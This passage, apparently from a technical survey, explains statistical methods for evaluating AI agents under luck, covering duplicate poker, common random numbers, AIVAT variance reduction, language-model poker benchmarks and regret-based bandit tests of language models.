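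In the table, Eslami's and Laak's results mostly moved in opposite directions, as they should when each man holds the cards that the other's opponent had. The spread of the combined results implies a standard error of about $1,600 for the four-session total, compared with about $3,400 if the two men's cards had been unrelated. Four sessions give only rough estimates of these errors, but even the smaller one is much larger than the $395 lead, so the lead could easily be due to luck.

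Some luck remains because the same cards can lead to different betting. According to the University of Alberta, the whole margin could have come from one or two hands in which Polaris folded and the human with the same cards played on. AAAI, the artificial-intelligence association that hosted the match, had warned that even 10,000 hands might not identify the better player. *The Second Man-Machine* (Harris, 2008) reports that an improved Polaris beat a larger human team a year later, also in duplicate.

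Current contests between AI agents use the same format. Softmax's poker ladder plays each shuffled deck twice, and the players move halfway round the table between the two hands. This is ordinary duplicate play when there are two players, but with six, each player swaps cards only with the player opposite, so two players who share a pair of seats with good cards still have an advantage over the others. Complete balance would take six hands per deck.

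### Language models at a ten-seat table

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) tested language models at ten-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. The first ten models played 100 games of 100 hands each, using ten fixed shuffles and ten random seatings for each. TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft, then used the models' finishing order to estimate each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate.

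The results would have meant little without such repetition. When Vals AI kept the seating the same and changed only the shuffle, one model's final chip count varied widely across five shuffles. A model that finished first in one seating went out early in another. In a single hand that several models played with the same pair of aces, the results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467 by a model that had started the hand with 209.

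The design only partly balances the cards. If the seatings are independent random orders, each model will on average occupy only six or seven of the ten seats for a given shuffle. Moving everyone one seat at a time would instead give each model every hand. Players also keep their chips from one hand to the next and can't buy more, so one early all-in bet changes the rest of the game even though the cards stay the same.

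Rating models by finishing order limits the influence of a few very large pots, but it also changes what counts as skill. A model that usually finishes third can get a better rating than one that often goes out early and occasionally wins everything, even if the second model wins more chips on average. In December 2025, GPT 5.2 was rated highest of the 17 models at 1,132, and Vals AI described its lead over third-placed Gemini 3 Flash as marginal.

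### How far the seed settles a game

Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, measured how much the shuffles and dice rolls matter in 15 tabletop games. They fixed 200 seeds for each game and had equally skilled search programs play each seed 1,000 times, with the programs' own random choices varying. The table shows the range of the first player's win rate across the middle 95% of seeds, in percentage points.

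| Game | Range of win rates |
|---|---|
| Connect 4 (no chance events) | 6 |
| Dominion | 27 |
| Seven Wonders | 34 |
| Hearts | 52 |
| Love Letter | 87 |
| Poker | 99 |

The 6 points for Connect 4 are just the noise left after 1,000 games. In poker, some shuffles made it practically impossible for one side to win, partly because each player had only five big blinds and a match often lasted a few hands.

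The seed generally mattered more when the players were better, because weak players fail to use good luck. In Catan, a trading game, the seed had no effect on players who moved at random, but with stronger programs the range was 51 points. Fixing only the board gave a range of 31 points, and fixing only the dice gave 11.

It might seem that randomness in both the game and the agents calls for wider error bars on a win rate, but Goodman and colleagues prove that it doesn't if every game has a new seed. Let q be an agent's chance of winning with a particular seed, and p the average of q over all seeds. The variance of one result is

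E(q(1 − q)) + Var(q) = p(1 − p)

This is the variance of a coin toss with probability p, so the usual binomial interval is correct unless several games share a seed, in which case their results are no longer independent. The formula also covers only wins and losses, so for chips or points the analyst has to estimate the variance from the scores.

Playing each seed twice with the seats exchanged removes the Var(q) term when the agents are equally good. In poker, this reduced the variance per game from 0.249 to 0.113. Goodman and colleagues report that the 95% interval from 1,000 games narrowed from 6.2 points to 3.5, but those variances imply a width of about 4.2. In the ten other games for which they calculated the interval, it narrowed by at most a tenth. Exchanging seats helps much more when the seed nearly decides the result, because even a seed that gives one side a 70% chance of winning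 leaves a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an even game.

### When the draws stop matching

Two agents tested with the same seed can still face different events. A typical random-number generator turns a seed into a fixed list of numbers, and the program takes the next one whenever it needs a random draw. If one agent's action triggers an extra draw, every later event in its run gets a different number than in the other agent's run.

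*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic. The first random number decides whether person 1 catches the disease. If so, the second sets the incubation time and the third decides whether person 2 falls ill. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation time and uses the second number for person 2, so person 2's outcome may change for no medical reason. Each scenario's average is still correct, but pairing the scenarios may no longer reduce the variance and can even increase it.

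The mismatch can begin before an agent's first action. Patterson and colleagues describe two neural networks of different sizes whose starting weights come from the same random number generator that the environment uses. The larger network draws more numbers from it, so the two agents begin in different places. Giving the agent and the environment separate generators prevents this, but it doesn't help once the agents' actions trigger different events.

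The more thorough remedy is to calculate each draw from the seed and a label for the event, so that the order of events doesn't matter. Sakib's labels combine the tool, the record requested, and how many times the agent has already made that request. They leave out the wording, so an agent can't avoid a failure by rephrasing the request. Someone still has to decide which events count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues note that if a patient meets different nurses in two versions of a hospital simulation, the draw for infection could be tied either to the appointment or to the particular patient and nurse.

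### Too few seeds, or seeds that agents have seen

A small set of shared draws can favor one style of play. If most of the shuffles in a poker test give the opponents weak hands, reckless betting will look like skill, and rerunning the same shuffles will only repeat the mistake. Goodman and colleagues found signs of this when they varied the skill of both players together. On 16% of poker shuffles, compared with about 2% expected by chance, the first player's win rate at a middling skill level was clearly higher or lower than at both the next weaker and the next stronger level. They suggest that a middling player may overrate a fair hand and bet heavily, which is a bad policy in general but wins when the opponent has a weak hand.

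The solution is to use more seeds, even if that means fewer runs on each. This matters even more when estimating one agent's average score, where sharing draws is a disadvantage. According to a formula Sakib gives, if the schedule of failures accounts for half of the variance, eight runs on a single schedule estimate the average less precisely than two runs on separate schedules.

Agents and their developers can also learn fixed seeds. A developer who keeps adjusting an agent until it does well on ten known shuffles may have improved its play only on those shuffles. *TANDEM* (2026), a study of methods for training teams of agents, guards against this with three separate sets of seeds. The agents train on about 12,000 simulated worlds, the researchers follow their progress on a second set, and the published scores come from 100 worlds that the agents have never seen. All methods are tested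 on the same 100 worlds, so the comparison is still paired. But each method produced only one trained agent per task, so the tests compare those agents rather than the training methods.

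## Subtracting luck from poker results

Duplicate play leaves some of the luck of the cards in the results. Poker testers can remove more of it by using the odds of every card to calculate how lucky each hand was, then subtracting that luck from the result. This gives a much more precise estimate of skill.

Most of this research uses heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas Hold'em. Before each hand, both players post forced bets, the larger of which is the big blind. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). The players can bet after each deal, and if nobody folds, the better hand wins the pot. Researchers give win rates in big blinds per hundred hands, or bb/100. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong professional wins about 5 bb/100.

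### Why chip counts fail

In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four of the world's top ten heads-up players. The humans finished $732,713 ahead in play money, or a little over 9 big blinds per 100 hands. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) describes the match as a statistical tie, though professionals consider a lead of that size huge.

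Chip counts are this unreliable because players can win or lose so much in a single hand. In no-limit poker, the result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 26 big blinds. If the hands are independent, an average over 80,000 of them has a standard error of 26/√80,000, or 0.092 big blinds per hand. That is 9.2 bb/100, about as large as the humans' lead. Burch and colleagues judge the result a little more favorably and place it on the edge of significance. Comparisons between the four professionals are even less reliable. Bjorn Li won 26 bb/100 and Jason Les lost 4, but each played only 20,000 hands, so both figures have a standard error of about 18.

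PokerBattle.ai, a 2025 event for language models, had far fewer hands. Nine models played for five days at blinds of $10 and $20, and tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* reports a total of 3,799 hands. OpenAI's o3 won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok won $28,796. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes o3 as the most consistent player, but also reports that it won three of the five biggest pots.

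A few large pots could have decided the order. The models bought in for $2,000 at a time, according to Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits*. If two models each bet a full $2,000 stack against each other, reversing the result of that hand changes the gap between them by $8,000, more than the $7,895 between first and third place.

### Luck at the deal, skill at the decision

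A player's expected profit changes whenever the dealer turns up a card or someone makes a decision, and these changes add up to the hand's final result. In his analysis of the Lederer–Minieri match, Schoenberg counted the changes at deals as luck and those at decisions as skill. *Distinguishing luck from skill through statistical simulation*, by Guo, Khuu and colleagues, including Schoenberg, tested these definitions on six simple computer strategies. Each of the 14 pairings played 3,000 hands, with each strategy in the big blind for half of them.

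The luck part should average zero, and the results were consistent with that. For the player in the big blind, average luck was within two standard errors of zero in 26 of the 28 combinations of pairing and position. When a strategy played against itself, luck and skill both averaged close to zero.

Removing the luck also made the results steadier. In one pairing, a cautious strategy won an average of 617 chips per hand from a looser one, with a standard error of 238. The skill part was 520 chips, with a standard error of 193. A tester measuring only the skill part would need about a third fewer hands for the same precision.

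Guo and colleagues also point out that average skill was larger than average luck in 26 of the 28 cases. This is weak evidence that skill dominates poker, because luck averages zero in the long run and even a tiny difference in skill will eventually exceed it.

Schoenberg's method counts some luck as skill, such as when one player's aces meet another's kings. This can distort the assessment of a single match, but it doesn't bias a long-run average. Each player is equally likely to get the aces, and the amount subtracted for luck averages zero, so the skill part has the same average as the chips won or lost. The misattributed pots only leave some noise in the score.

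### Correcting for the cards

Statisticians would call the luck part a control variate, a quantity with a known average that rises and falls with the result. If X is the result, Y is the control variate and c is a multiplier, the adjusted result is

X − c × (Y − E(Y))

The subtracted part averages zero, so the adjusted result has the same average as X. With the best choice of c, the variance falls to 1 − r² times its original value, where r is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of runs needed for the same precision by 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%.

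The method also works outside poker. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes its use in the Trading Agent Competition, where programs ran simulated computer manufacturers and competed for parts over a simulated year. Researchers adjusted the results for how favorable the random conditions had been.

In poker, each card gets its own correction:

correction = expected value before the card − estimated value after it

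Suppose each player has put 40 big blinds into the pot and only the river is to come. Nine of the 44 unseen cards would give the agent the winning hand. Its expected result is 9/44 × 80 − 40, a loss of 23.6 big blinds. If one of the nine cards comes, the agent wins 40, and the correction is −23.6 − 40 = −63.6. If it loses 40, the correction is −23.6 + 40 = +16.4. The adjusted result is −23.6 either way, so the last card no longer affects the score.

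Earlier in a hand, nobody can calculate the expected result exactly, because it depends on future betting. The tester needs a value function, a rule that estimates a player's expected winnings in any situation. Let p(o) be the probability of card o and u(o) the estimated value after it is dealt. The expected value before the deal is the sum of p(o)u(o) over all possible cards. The correction for luck is the difference between u(o) and this sum. Since u(o) averages to the same sum over many deals, the correction averages zero even if the estimates are poor.

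A bad value function removes less noise, and can add some, but it doesn't favor either player in the long run. Burch and colleagues note that because the estimate is unbiased, players also can't raise their expected scores by adapting their play to the scoring method.

### From DIVAT to AIVAT

The first poker methods of this kind, DIVAT and MIVAT, correct for the luck of the cards. DIVAT takes its value estimates from a fixed strategy playing every seat, and MIVAT extends the idea to any value function. Neither corrects for luck in players' random choices, such as when an opponent who bluffs half the time happens to bluff at a bad moment.

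A different method, called imaginary observations, uses knowledge of one player's strategy. Suppose that a program bets on the river and the agent calls, with 20 big blinds at stake for each. The program's strategy makes it twice as likely to hold a strong hand here as a bluff. The agent can't see the program's cards, so it was equally likely to play this way against either holding. The tester can therefore score the hand as 2/3 × (−20) + 1/3 × 20, or −6.7 big blinds, whatever the program actually held. The tester doesn't need to know the agent's strategy, because the agent's probability of playing this way cancels out.

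AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", combines these methods and adds a correction for the known player's random actions. Burch and colleagues treat each such action like a card, since its probability is known:

AIVAT score = average result over the known player's possible hands + corrections for cards + corrections for the known player's actions

Within each correction, AIVAT also averages over the hands that were possible at that point. When it corrects for a shared card, for example, it includes cases in which the program held that card itself.

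The earlier example can illustrate the action correction if, for brevity, the program's cards stay fixed. Before the river, each player had put in 10 big blinds, and the program then bet 30 more. With these cards, its strategy is to bet half the time and check half the time. The value function gives the agent −10.0 after a bet, because the agent should fold and lose only the 10 big blinds it has put in. After a check, it gives 9/44 × 20 − 10 = −5.9, assuming no more betting. The agent's value before the program acts is the average of the two, −8.0.

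| Event | Agent's value before | Agent's value after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program bets 30 | −8.0 | −10.0 | +2.0 |
| The agent calls | −10.0 | −23.6 | None |
| A winning card comes | −23.6 | +40.0 | −63.6 |

The agent won 40 big blinds, but its adjusted result is 40 + 2.0 − 63.6 = −21.6. The call was a mistake that loses 13.6 big blinds on average. This loss can't be seen in the chip count, but the adjusted result includes it in full because AIVAT does not correct for the agent's own decisions.

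A careless implementation could lose this property. *PokerSkill* (2026), a study of language models playing poker, writes the correction as a sum over all the steps of a hand. If that sum included the tested agent's actions, it would subtract the mistakes the test is meant to measure.

A poor value function does not shift the agent's score on average, as the same example shows. If the function wrongly valued the agent's position at +5 after a bet, the correction would be −5.5 when the program bets and +5.5 when it checks. The two corrections are equally likely, so they average to zero.

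### How many hands it saves

Burch and colleagues compared the methods on a million hands of no-limit Hold'em in which a simple program played against itself. The standard deviations in the table appear to be in big blinds per hand. The last column is calculated from them.

| Method | Standard deviation | Hands needed for a standard error of 4 bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 421,000 |
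| MIVAT | 21.29 | 283,000 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 16.07 | 161,000 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 41,000 |

AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands as chip counting for the same precision. Its advantage was almost as large when the simple program faced a much stronger opponent. The value function was crude in both tests because it came from a simplified version of poker that did not distinguish between most card situations.

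In Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker invented for research, the value function can be nearly perfect. AIVAT cut the standard deviation there from 3.51 chips to 0.006 when the players used the strategy the value function was based on. When one player raised and called at random, the value function no longer matched the play, and the standard deviation fell only from 5.76 chips to 1.44.

In that second experiment, using the random player's strategy as well raised the standard deviation from 1.44 to 1.78. This result also complicates the claim in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) that AIVAT becomes more powerful as more players' strategies are known. Extra corrections help only if the value function is reasonably accurate for the situations they cover.

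### Matches against professionals

Burch and colleagues' main test was a match between DeepStack and 33 professionals from 17 countries, who played 44,852 hands in all. DeepStack won by 49.2 bb/100, with a 95% interval of ±22.0. AIVAT changed the estimate to 48.6 and the interval to ±4.0. The paper reports an 85% cut in the standard deviation, which would mean that 44 times fewer hands are needed for the same precision, but these intervals imply a cut of 82% and a factor of about 30.

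DeepStack's raw lead over the professionals as a group was already more than four standard errors, so AIVAT wasn't needed to show that DeepStack had beaten them. AIVAT helped more in judging individual matches. Eleven players finished their 3,000 hands, and DeepStack's lead was significant against four of them when measured in chips and against ten when measured with AIVAT. The table shows DeepStack's win rate against three of the eleven, in bb/100 with 95% intervals.

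| Opponent | By chips | By AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −51.5 ± 57.5 | 7.0 ± 11.9 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −8.7 ± 75.3 | 41.1 ± 13.8 |
| Phil Laak | 77.4 ± 67.7 | 21.2 ± 14.3 |

Sturc and Lesnoy both finished with more chips than DeepStack. After AIVAT's correction for luck, Sturc's match is undecided, but Lesnoy clearly played worse than DeepStack. Laak lost heavily, though mostly through bad luck.

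Libratus, another poker program from that period, played four professionals from morning to evening for 20 days. Its developers used simpler corrections for luck and got a statistically significant result only for the four players combined.

AIVAT also works when only winning the match counts. In freezeout matches, two players play until one has all the chips. DeepStack won 14 of 28 such matches against people, a win rate of 50% ± 20 points. Burch and colleagues used a player's share of the chips as the value function, to estimate its chance of winning the match, and got an adjusted win rate of 59% ± 1.8 points. Counting wins alone would take nearly 3,000 matches to reach that precision.

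### Re-ranking the language models

The clearest example with current AI agents is the benchmark from GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software. The company's program, GTO Wizard AI, approximates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. The program beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

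In March 2026, Provost and colleagues published results for language models that each played 5,000 hands against the program. The models received a text description of each situation and had no calculators or other tools. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The table shows the nine best models by adjusted score, in bb/100, with their rank by chips in brackets.

| Model | Chips won | AIVAT score | Standard error |
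|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 (6) | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 (1) | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 (4) | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 (2) | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 (3) | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −44.7 (8) | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 (7) | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −24.7 (5) | −39.2 | 4.9 |
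| Kimi K2.5 | −53.2 (9) | −41.4 | 6.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both won chips from a superhuman program, each at several times a good professional's win rate. After the adjustment for luck, both models have losing scores, more than four standard errors below zero. GPT-5.3 with extra high reasoning moves from sixth place to first.

The benchmark also publishes each part of the correction. GPT-5.4's 29.1 bb/100 falls to 5.5 after averaging over the hands the program could have held. Lucky cards account for another 9.6, and the program's random choices account for 13.8. Subtracting both from 5.5 gives −17.9, which matches the published score apart from rounding. For every other model, the same calculation comes within about 0.2 of the published score.

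The two rankings of these nine models have a correlation of only 0.60, where 1 means the same order. The correlation across all 15 language-model entries is 0.91, but mostly because the weakest models are so much worse that the difference is clear despite luck. GPT-4, for example, lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) after adjustment.

Subtracting the luck variance, as in the baseball example, gives a reliability of about 0.79 for the nine adjusted scores. If the true variance estimated from those scores is right, the chip counts had a reliability of only about 0.10. Nine models are too few for exact figures, but chip counts were clearly a very poor guide to skill in this test.

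Even the adjusted ranking has many near ties. GPT-5.3's lead over fifth-placed Claude Opus 4.5 is about one standard error, so the order of the top five could easily be luck. Its leads over the three Gemini models are between 2.9 and 4.0 standard errors, which is much stronger evidence of a difference in skill. If the true gap between the top two models is the 1.8 bb/100 observed, each would have to play about 280,000 hands for an 80% chance of detecting it. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915, so its 280,000 would cost over $100,000.

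The benchmark's detailed results are a more reliable source for standard errors than its summary table, which labels every margin as a standard deviation. The table's margins for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 are actually one standard error, while those for the other models are 1.96 standard errors. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore has a margin of 8.6 and GPT-5.3 a margin of 3, although Opus's standard error is only about 45% larger.

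A program that folds whenever it can't check loses 64.6 big blinds per 100 hands. Grok 4 and GPT-4o lost about 60, with standard errors of almost 8, so neither was measurably better than that program.

### Cheaper tests and newer results

According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, which ranks agents by adjusted win rate, no language model had beaten the program as of June 2026. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, while *PokerSkill*, which used the same benchmark, puts the factor at about 30. The nine models' scores fit the larger figure better, because their chip counts typically differ from their adjusted scores by 23 bb/100, while the adjusted scores have a typical standard error of 4.3.

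The saving matters because the leading language models cost $70–300 per 1,000 hands to run, according to *PokerSkill*. At that price, matching the precision of 5,000 luck-adjusted hands with raw chip counts would cost $10,500–45,000 for each configuration tested.

Testers can save more by stopping as soon as the result is clear, but ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid when checked repeatedly. A tester who checks a 95% interval after every hand and stops the first time it excludes zero will declare a winner between equal players far more than 5% of the time. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines AIVAT with intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks them, and reports tests that are 74 times cheaper.

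Other poker events have the models play each other. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, added heads-up no-limit poker to their Game Arena in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a leaderboard and a knockout tournament for the leaderboard's top eight models. The tournament result is less informative than the leaderboard because, if the best model has a 60% chance of winning each match, it has only a 22% chance of winning all three rounds.

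### What the method requires

AIVAT needs the strategy of at least one player, which makes it hard to use in contests between language models. GTO Wizard AI can report the probability of each action it considered, but a language model normally outputs only the action it took. Without any player's strategy, AIVAT reduces to MIVAT, which cut the number of hands needed by only about a third in Burch and colleagues' test. The same limitation applies to PokerBattle.ai, Vals AI's ten-seat table and the Game Arena. But one known strategy is enough even at a larger table, and researchers used AIVAT when the program Pluribus played against five people at once.

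A tester could estimate a language model's probabilities by asking it to play the same situation many times. But an error in those probabilities can bias the score, unlike an error in the value function. In the worked hand, suppose the program bets 60% of the time but the tester assumes 50%. The correction is +2.0 after a bet and −2.0 after a check, so it averages +0.4 instead of zero. The agent's score would be too high by an average of 0.4 big blinds each time the situation arose, and playing more hands would not remove the error.

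Calculating an exactly unbiased correction for luck requires knowing the probabilities of the chance events. Card games and simulators provide them, but nobody knows the true odds of a stock-market crash or a website failure. A tester can't calculate such a correction for those events, but can still replay recorded ones for every agent.

An adjusted score also measures performance against only one opponent. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit every weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who picks each move at random with equal probability, but anyone who noticed the habit could beat it every time. Provost and colleagues found similar habits in GPT-5.3. When GTO Wizard AI opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost all the rest. An observant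 opponent could exploit this by folding to the second raise. The benchmark doesn't measure exploitability, which is how much an agent would lose to the opponent best suited to beating it.

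## Scoring decisions by regret against an oracle policy

AIVAT subtracts the luck from the chips an agent won. A tester who knows what each available action was worth can grade the actions instead of the winnings. This requires a reference strategy, called an oracle policy. The agent's regret is the expected reward it gave up by not acting as the oracle policy would.

### Regret in a two-armed bandit

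The standard setting for regret is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, or "arms", whose payoffs it doesn't know, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. It has to try the arms to learn which is best, but choosing a poor arm gives it less reward on average than choosing the best one.

Suppose arm A pays 1 with a chance of 0.6, arm B pays 1 with a chance of 0.5, and both otherwise pay nothing. An agent makes 100 pulls and chooses A 80 times. Its expected reward is 80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.5 = 58. An agent that always chose A would expect 60, so the regret is 2, or 0.1 for each pull of B. In general,

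regret = sum over all pulls of (best arm's average payoff − chosen arm's average payoff)

The reward is much noisier. Its variance is 80 × 0.24 + 20 × 0.25 = 24.2, so its standard deviation is 4.9, and the agent could easily finish with 53 or 63 after making the same choices. Counting the pulls of B gives a run's regret exactly, but a tester who looked only at rewards would need about 95 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of showing that this agent is worse than one that always chooses A.

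Regret still depends partly on luck. If A happens to fail on its first few pulls, a sensible agent may switch to B and take a long time to return to A. Its regret will be high because its early evidence was misleading, so testers have to average over several runs.

### What the oracle knows

Regret depends on what information the oracle has. The table compares the same agent, whose expected reward is 58, to four oracles.

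| Oracle policy | Oracle's expected reward | Agent's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both payoff chances | 60 | 2 |
| Sticks to whichever single arm turns out to pay more over the 100 pulls | 60.2 | 2.2 |
| Foresees the outcome of every pull | 80 | 22 |
| Knows that one arm pays 0.6 and the other 0.5, but has to learn which is which | 57.4 | −0.6 |

The foreseeing oracle succeeds whenever at least one arm would, which has probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the arms are independent. It is a bad standard for skill because it counts bad luck against the agent. An agent that always chooses A makes no mistakes, but on 20% of pulls A fails when B would have succeeded, so its average shortfall is 20 points. The shortfall also has a standard deviation of 4 points from run to run, so the score again depends on luck.

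The best single arm in hindsight does slightly better than 60 because B occasionally pays more over 100 pulls. This oracle is useful when the payoff chances aren't fixed, such as when an opponent keeps changing its behavior. An agent that switches arms at the right moments can beat this oracle and have negative regret.

Comparing an agent with the learning oracle is the fairest way to judge how well it used its information. In this example, the optimal policy is to choose whichever arm currently looks more likely to be better, and it still pulls the worse arm about 26 times in 100 on average. The agent's 20 pulls of B are therefore not a sign of poor play. If the agent started with the same information as the oracle, it probably had lucky early results.

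In larger problems the best learning policy is often too hard to calculate, so researchers compare agents with a good standard algorithm. A common choice is UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the arm with the highest value of

average payoff so far + α√(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of that arm, and α controls how much the algorithm explores. The second term is large for arms that UCB has rarely tried. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) tests agents that can see one another's choices. In that paper, UCB working alone had a regret of 0.25 per pull at round 100 against an oracle that knew the payoffs. A language model with a similar regret on that task would be doing about as well as a respectable algorithm.

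### The first bandit tests of language models

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and the other four each did so 40% of the time. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and most configurations of model and prompt had 10 or 20 runs. The only configuration that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a running summary of each button's results, and an instruction to reason step by step.

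Rewards alone would not have shown this. On a scale where 0 is the expected reward from always pressing a poor button and 1 is the expected reward from always pressing the best one, the successful configuration had a median reward of 0.47, while GPT-4 with the most basic prompt had 0.63. Yet in half of its ten runs, GPT-4 with the basic prompt never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. In other runs it settled on the best button early, and 100 rounds were too few for the failures to show in the median. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the test to 500 rounds, the model abandoned the best button in more than 60% of the runs, and its average reward fell well below UCB's.

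Average regret can also hide this kind of failure. In the two-armed example, one agent might have a regret of 2 in every run. Another might have no regret in 80% of its runs but never find the better arm in the other 20%, with a regret of 10 in each of those. Both average 2, but the second is a much worse choice for someone who will run it only once. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore reported how often an agent stopped trying the best arm, which is a good statistic to publish alongside the average.

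*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger set of tests, BanditBench, with 16 ordinary bandit tasks. It compared 32 combinations of model and method, and counted a win when one combination's reward over 30 runs was significantly higher than another's. Gemini 1.5 Pro won 45.5% of its comparisons when given the raw history and 60.0% when given a summary. UCB won 90.6%. A win rate depends on which combinations are compared and doesn't measure the size of each win, so these figures can't be converted into regret.

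*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the best fixed action in hindsight as its oracle, because the losses in its tests could change arbitrarily from round to round. After each round, the model saw the loss each action would have produced. A strategy is "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks toward zero for every sequence of losses. GPT-4's regret per round shrank this way on most random and gradually changing sequences. On one sequence with a regular pattern, its regret was negative, meaning its total loss was lower than the oracle's.

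GPT-4 failed when the losses depended on its choices. In one test with two actions, it stated its probabilities, and the researchers then assigned a loss of 10 to the action it favored and 0 to the other. An agent that commits fully to one action loses 10 in every round. The two actions' losses add up to 10 per round, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 on average, and the agent's regret averages at least 5 per round. Algorithms with a no-regret guarantee avoid this by shifting their probabilities gradually.

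### Where newer models lose reward

These results are an outdated guide to current models. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, showed models a finished history of a five-armed bandit and asked which arm to choose next. The right answer was the arm with the highest average in that history, so a misleading history could not lower the model's score. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled, while GPT-5-mini was always right.

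In harder versions, the best arm depended on a description of the situation. An answer was correct only if it named the truly best arm, which even a perfect reasoner could miss if the history was noisy. Harris and Slivkins therefore gave the same history to a simple linear regression. In a text-based version, the regression chose correctly about 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did worse. The comparison shows that GPT-5.2 missed information in the data, which its error rate alone could not show because noise also causes errors.

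An oracle can also show which part of a task an agent does badly. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), players had four buttons, one of which lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. They pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then had to name the odd one out. The best possible policy succeeds in 67.8% of games, because the evidence is sometimes too limited or misleading. People averaged about 61%, so only about 7 of the 39 points they fell short of a perfect score were avoidable.

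The researchers then used an exact Bayesian calculation to give the final answer from each player's button presses. The gap between the optimal policy's success rate and the calculation's measures how much the player lost by choosing uninformative buttons. The gap between the calculation's success rate and the player's measures how much the player lost by misreading the evidence. For eight models, switching to more extensive reasoning cut the losses from misreading by an average of 10.9 points, but those from poor button choices by only 3.0. After the switch, several models read the evidence at least as well as people did, but all of them chose buttons less well. Part of that difference may come from formatting errors, since the human version of the game blocked invalid choices and the text version did not.

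Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, did something similar with more recent models in a simulated protein laboratory. An agent has 60 measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000, most of which don't work at all. Each reading has random noise of about 7%, so a high reading can mean a good candidate or a lucky measurement. The agent can use each measurement to test a new candidate or retest an old one. At the end it names one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value, so a lucky reading can't raise its score. The table shows results on an artificial landscape where the best candidate has a true value of 8.76.

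| Agent | Measurements spent on retests | True value of final pick |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple rule that guesses which candidates work | 24% | 7.87 |
| The same rule, told which candidates work | 23% | 8.00 |

The three models have almost the same score for different reasons. Opus 4.7 retested so much that it never measured the better candidates, although it chose well among those it had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the simple rule, but often relied on a single reading. It lost 0.38 by choosing the wrong candidate among those it had measured, compared with 0.23 for the rule.

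The simple rules are not true oracles. Karim and Keon set each rule's number of retests after the runs, using the value that gave the best final picks. The models had no such tuning, and they worked without tools and with little or no reasoning. On real data from the protein GB1, the rule that was given which candidates worked scored 6.02, slightly less than the 6.09 of the rule without that information. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.36, though its lead over the rule without that information was uncertain.

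Models can lose to simple rules even when the feedback contains no noise. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had models search a tree of hidden rewards in which some branches start well and then stop improving. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found a reward worth 58% of the maximum, compared with 94% for a rule a few lines long. Splitting the queries among several independent attempts improved the models' results. The researchers prove that on these tasks splitting can't help an agent that already searches optimally, so the improvement is further evidence that the models searched badly.

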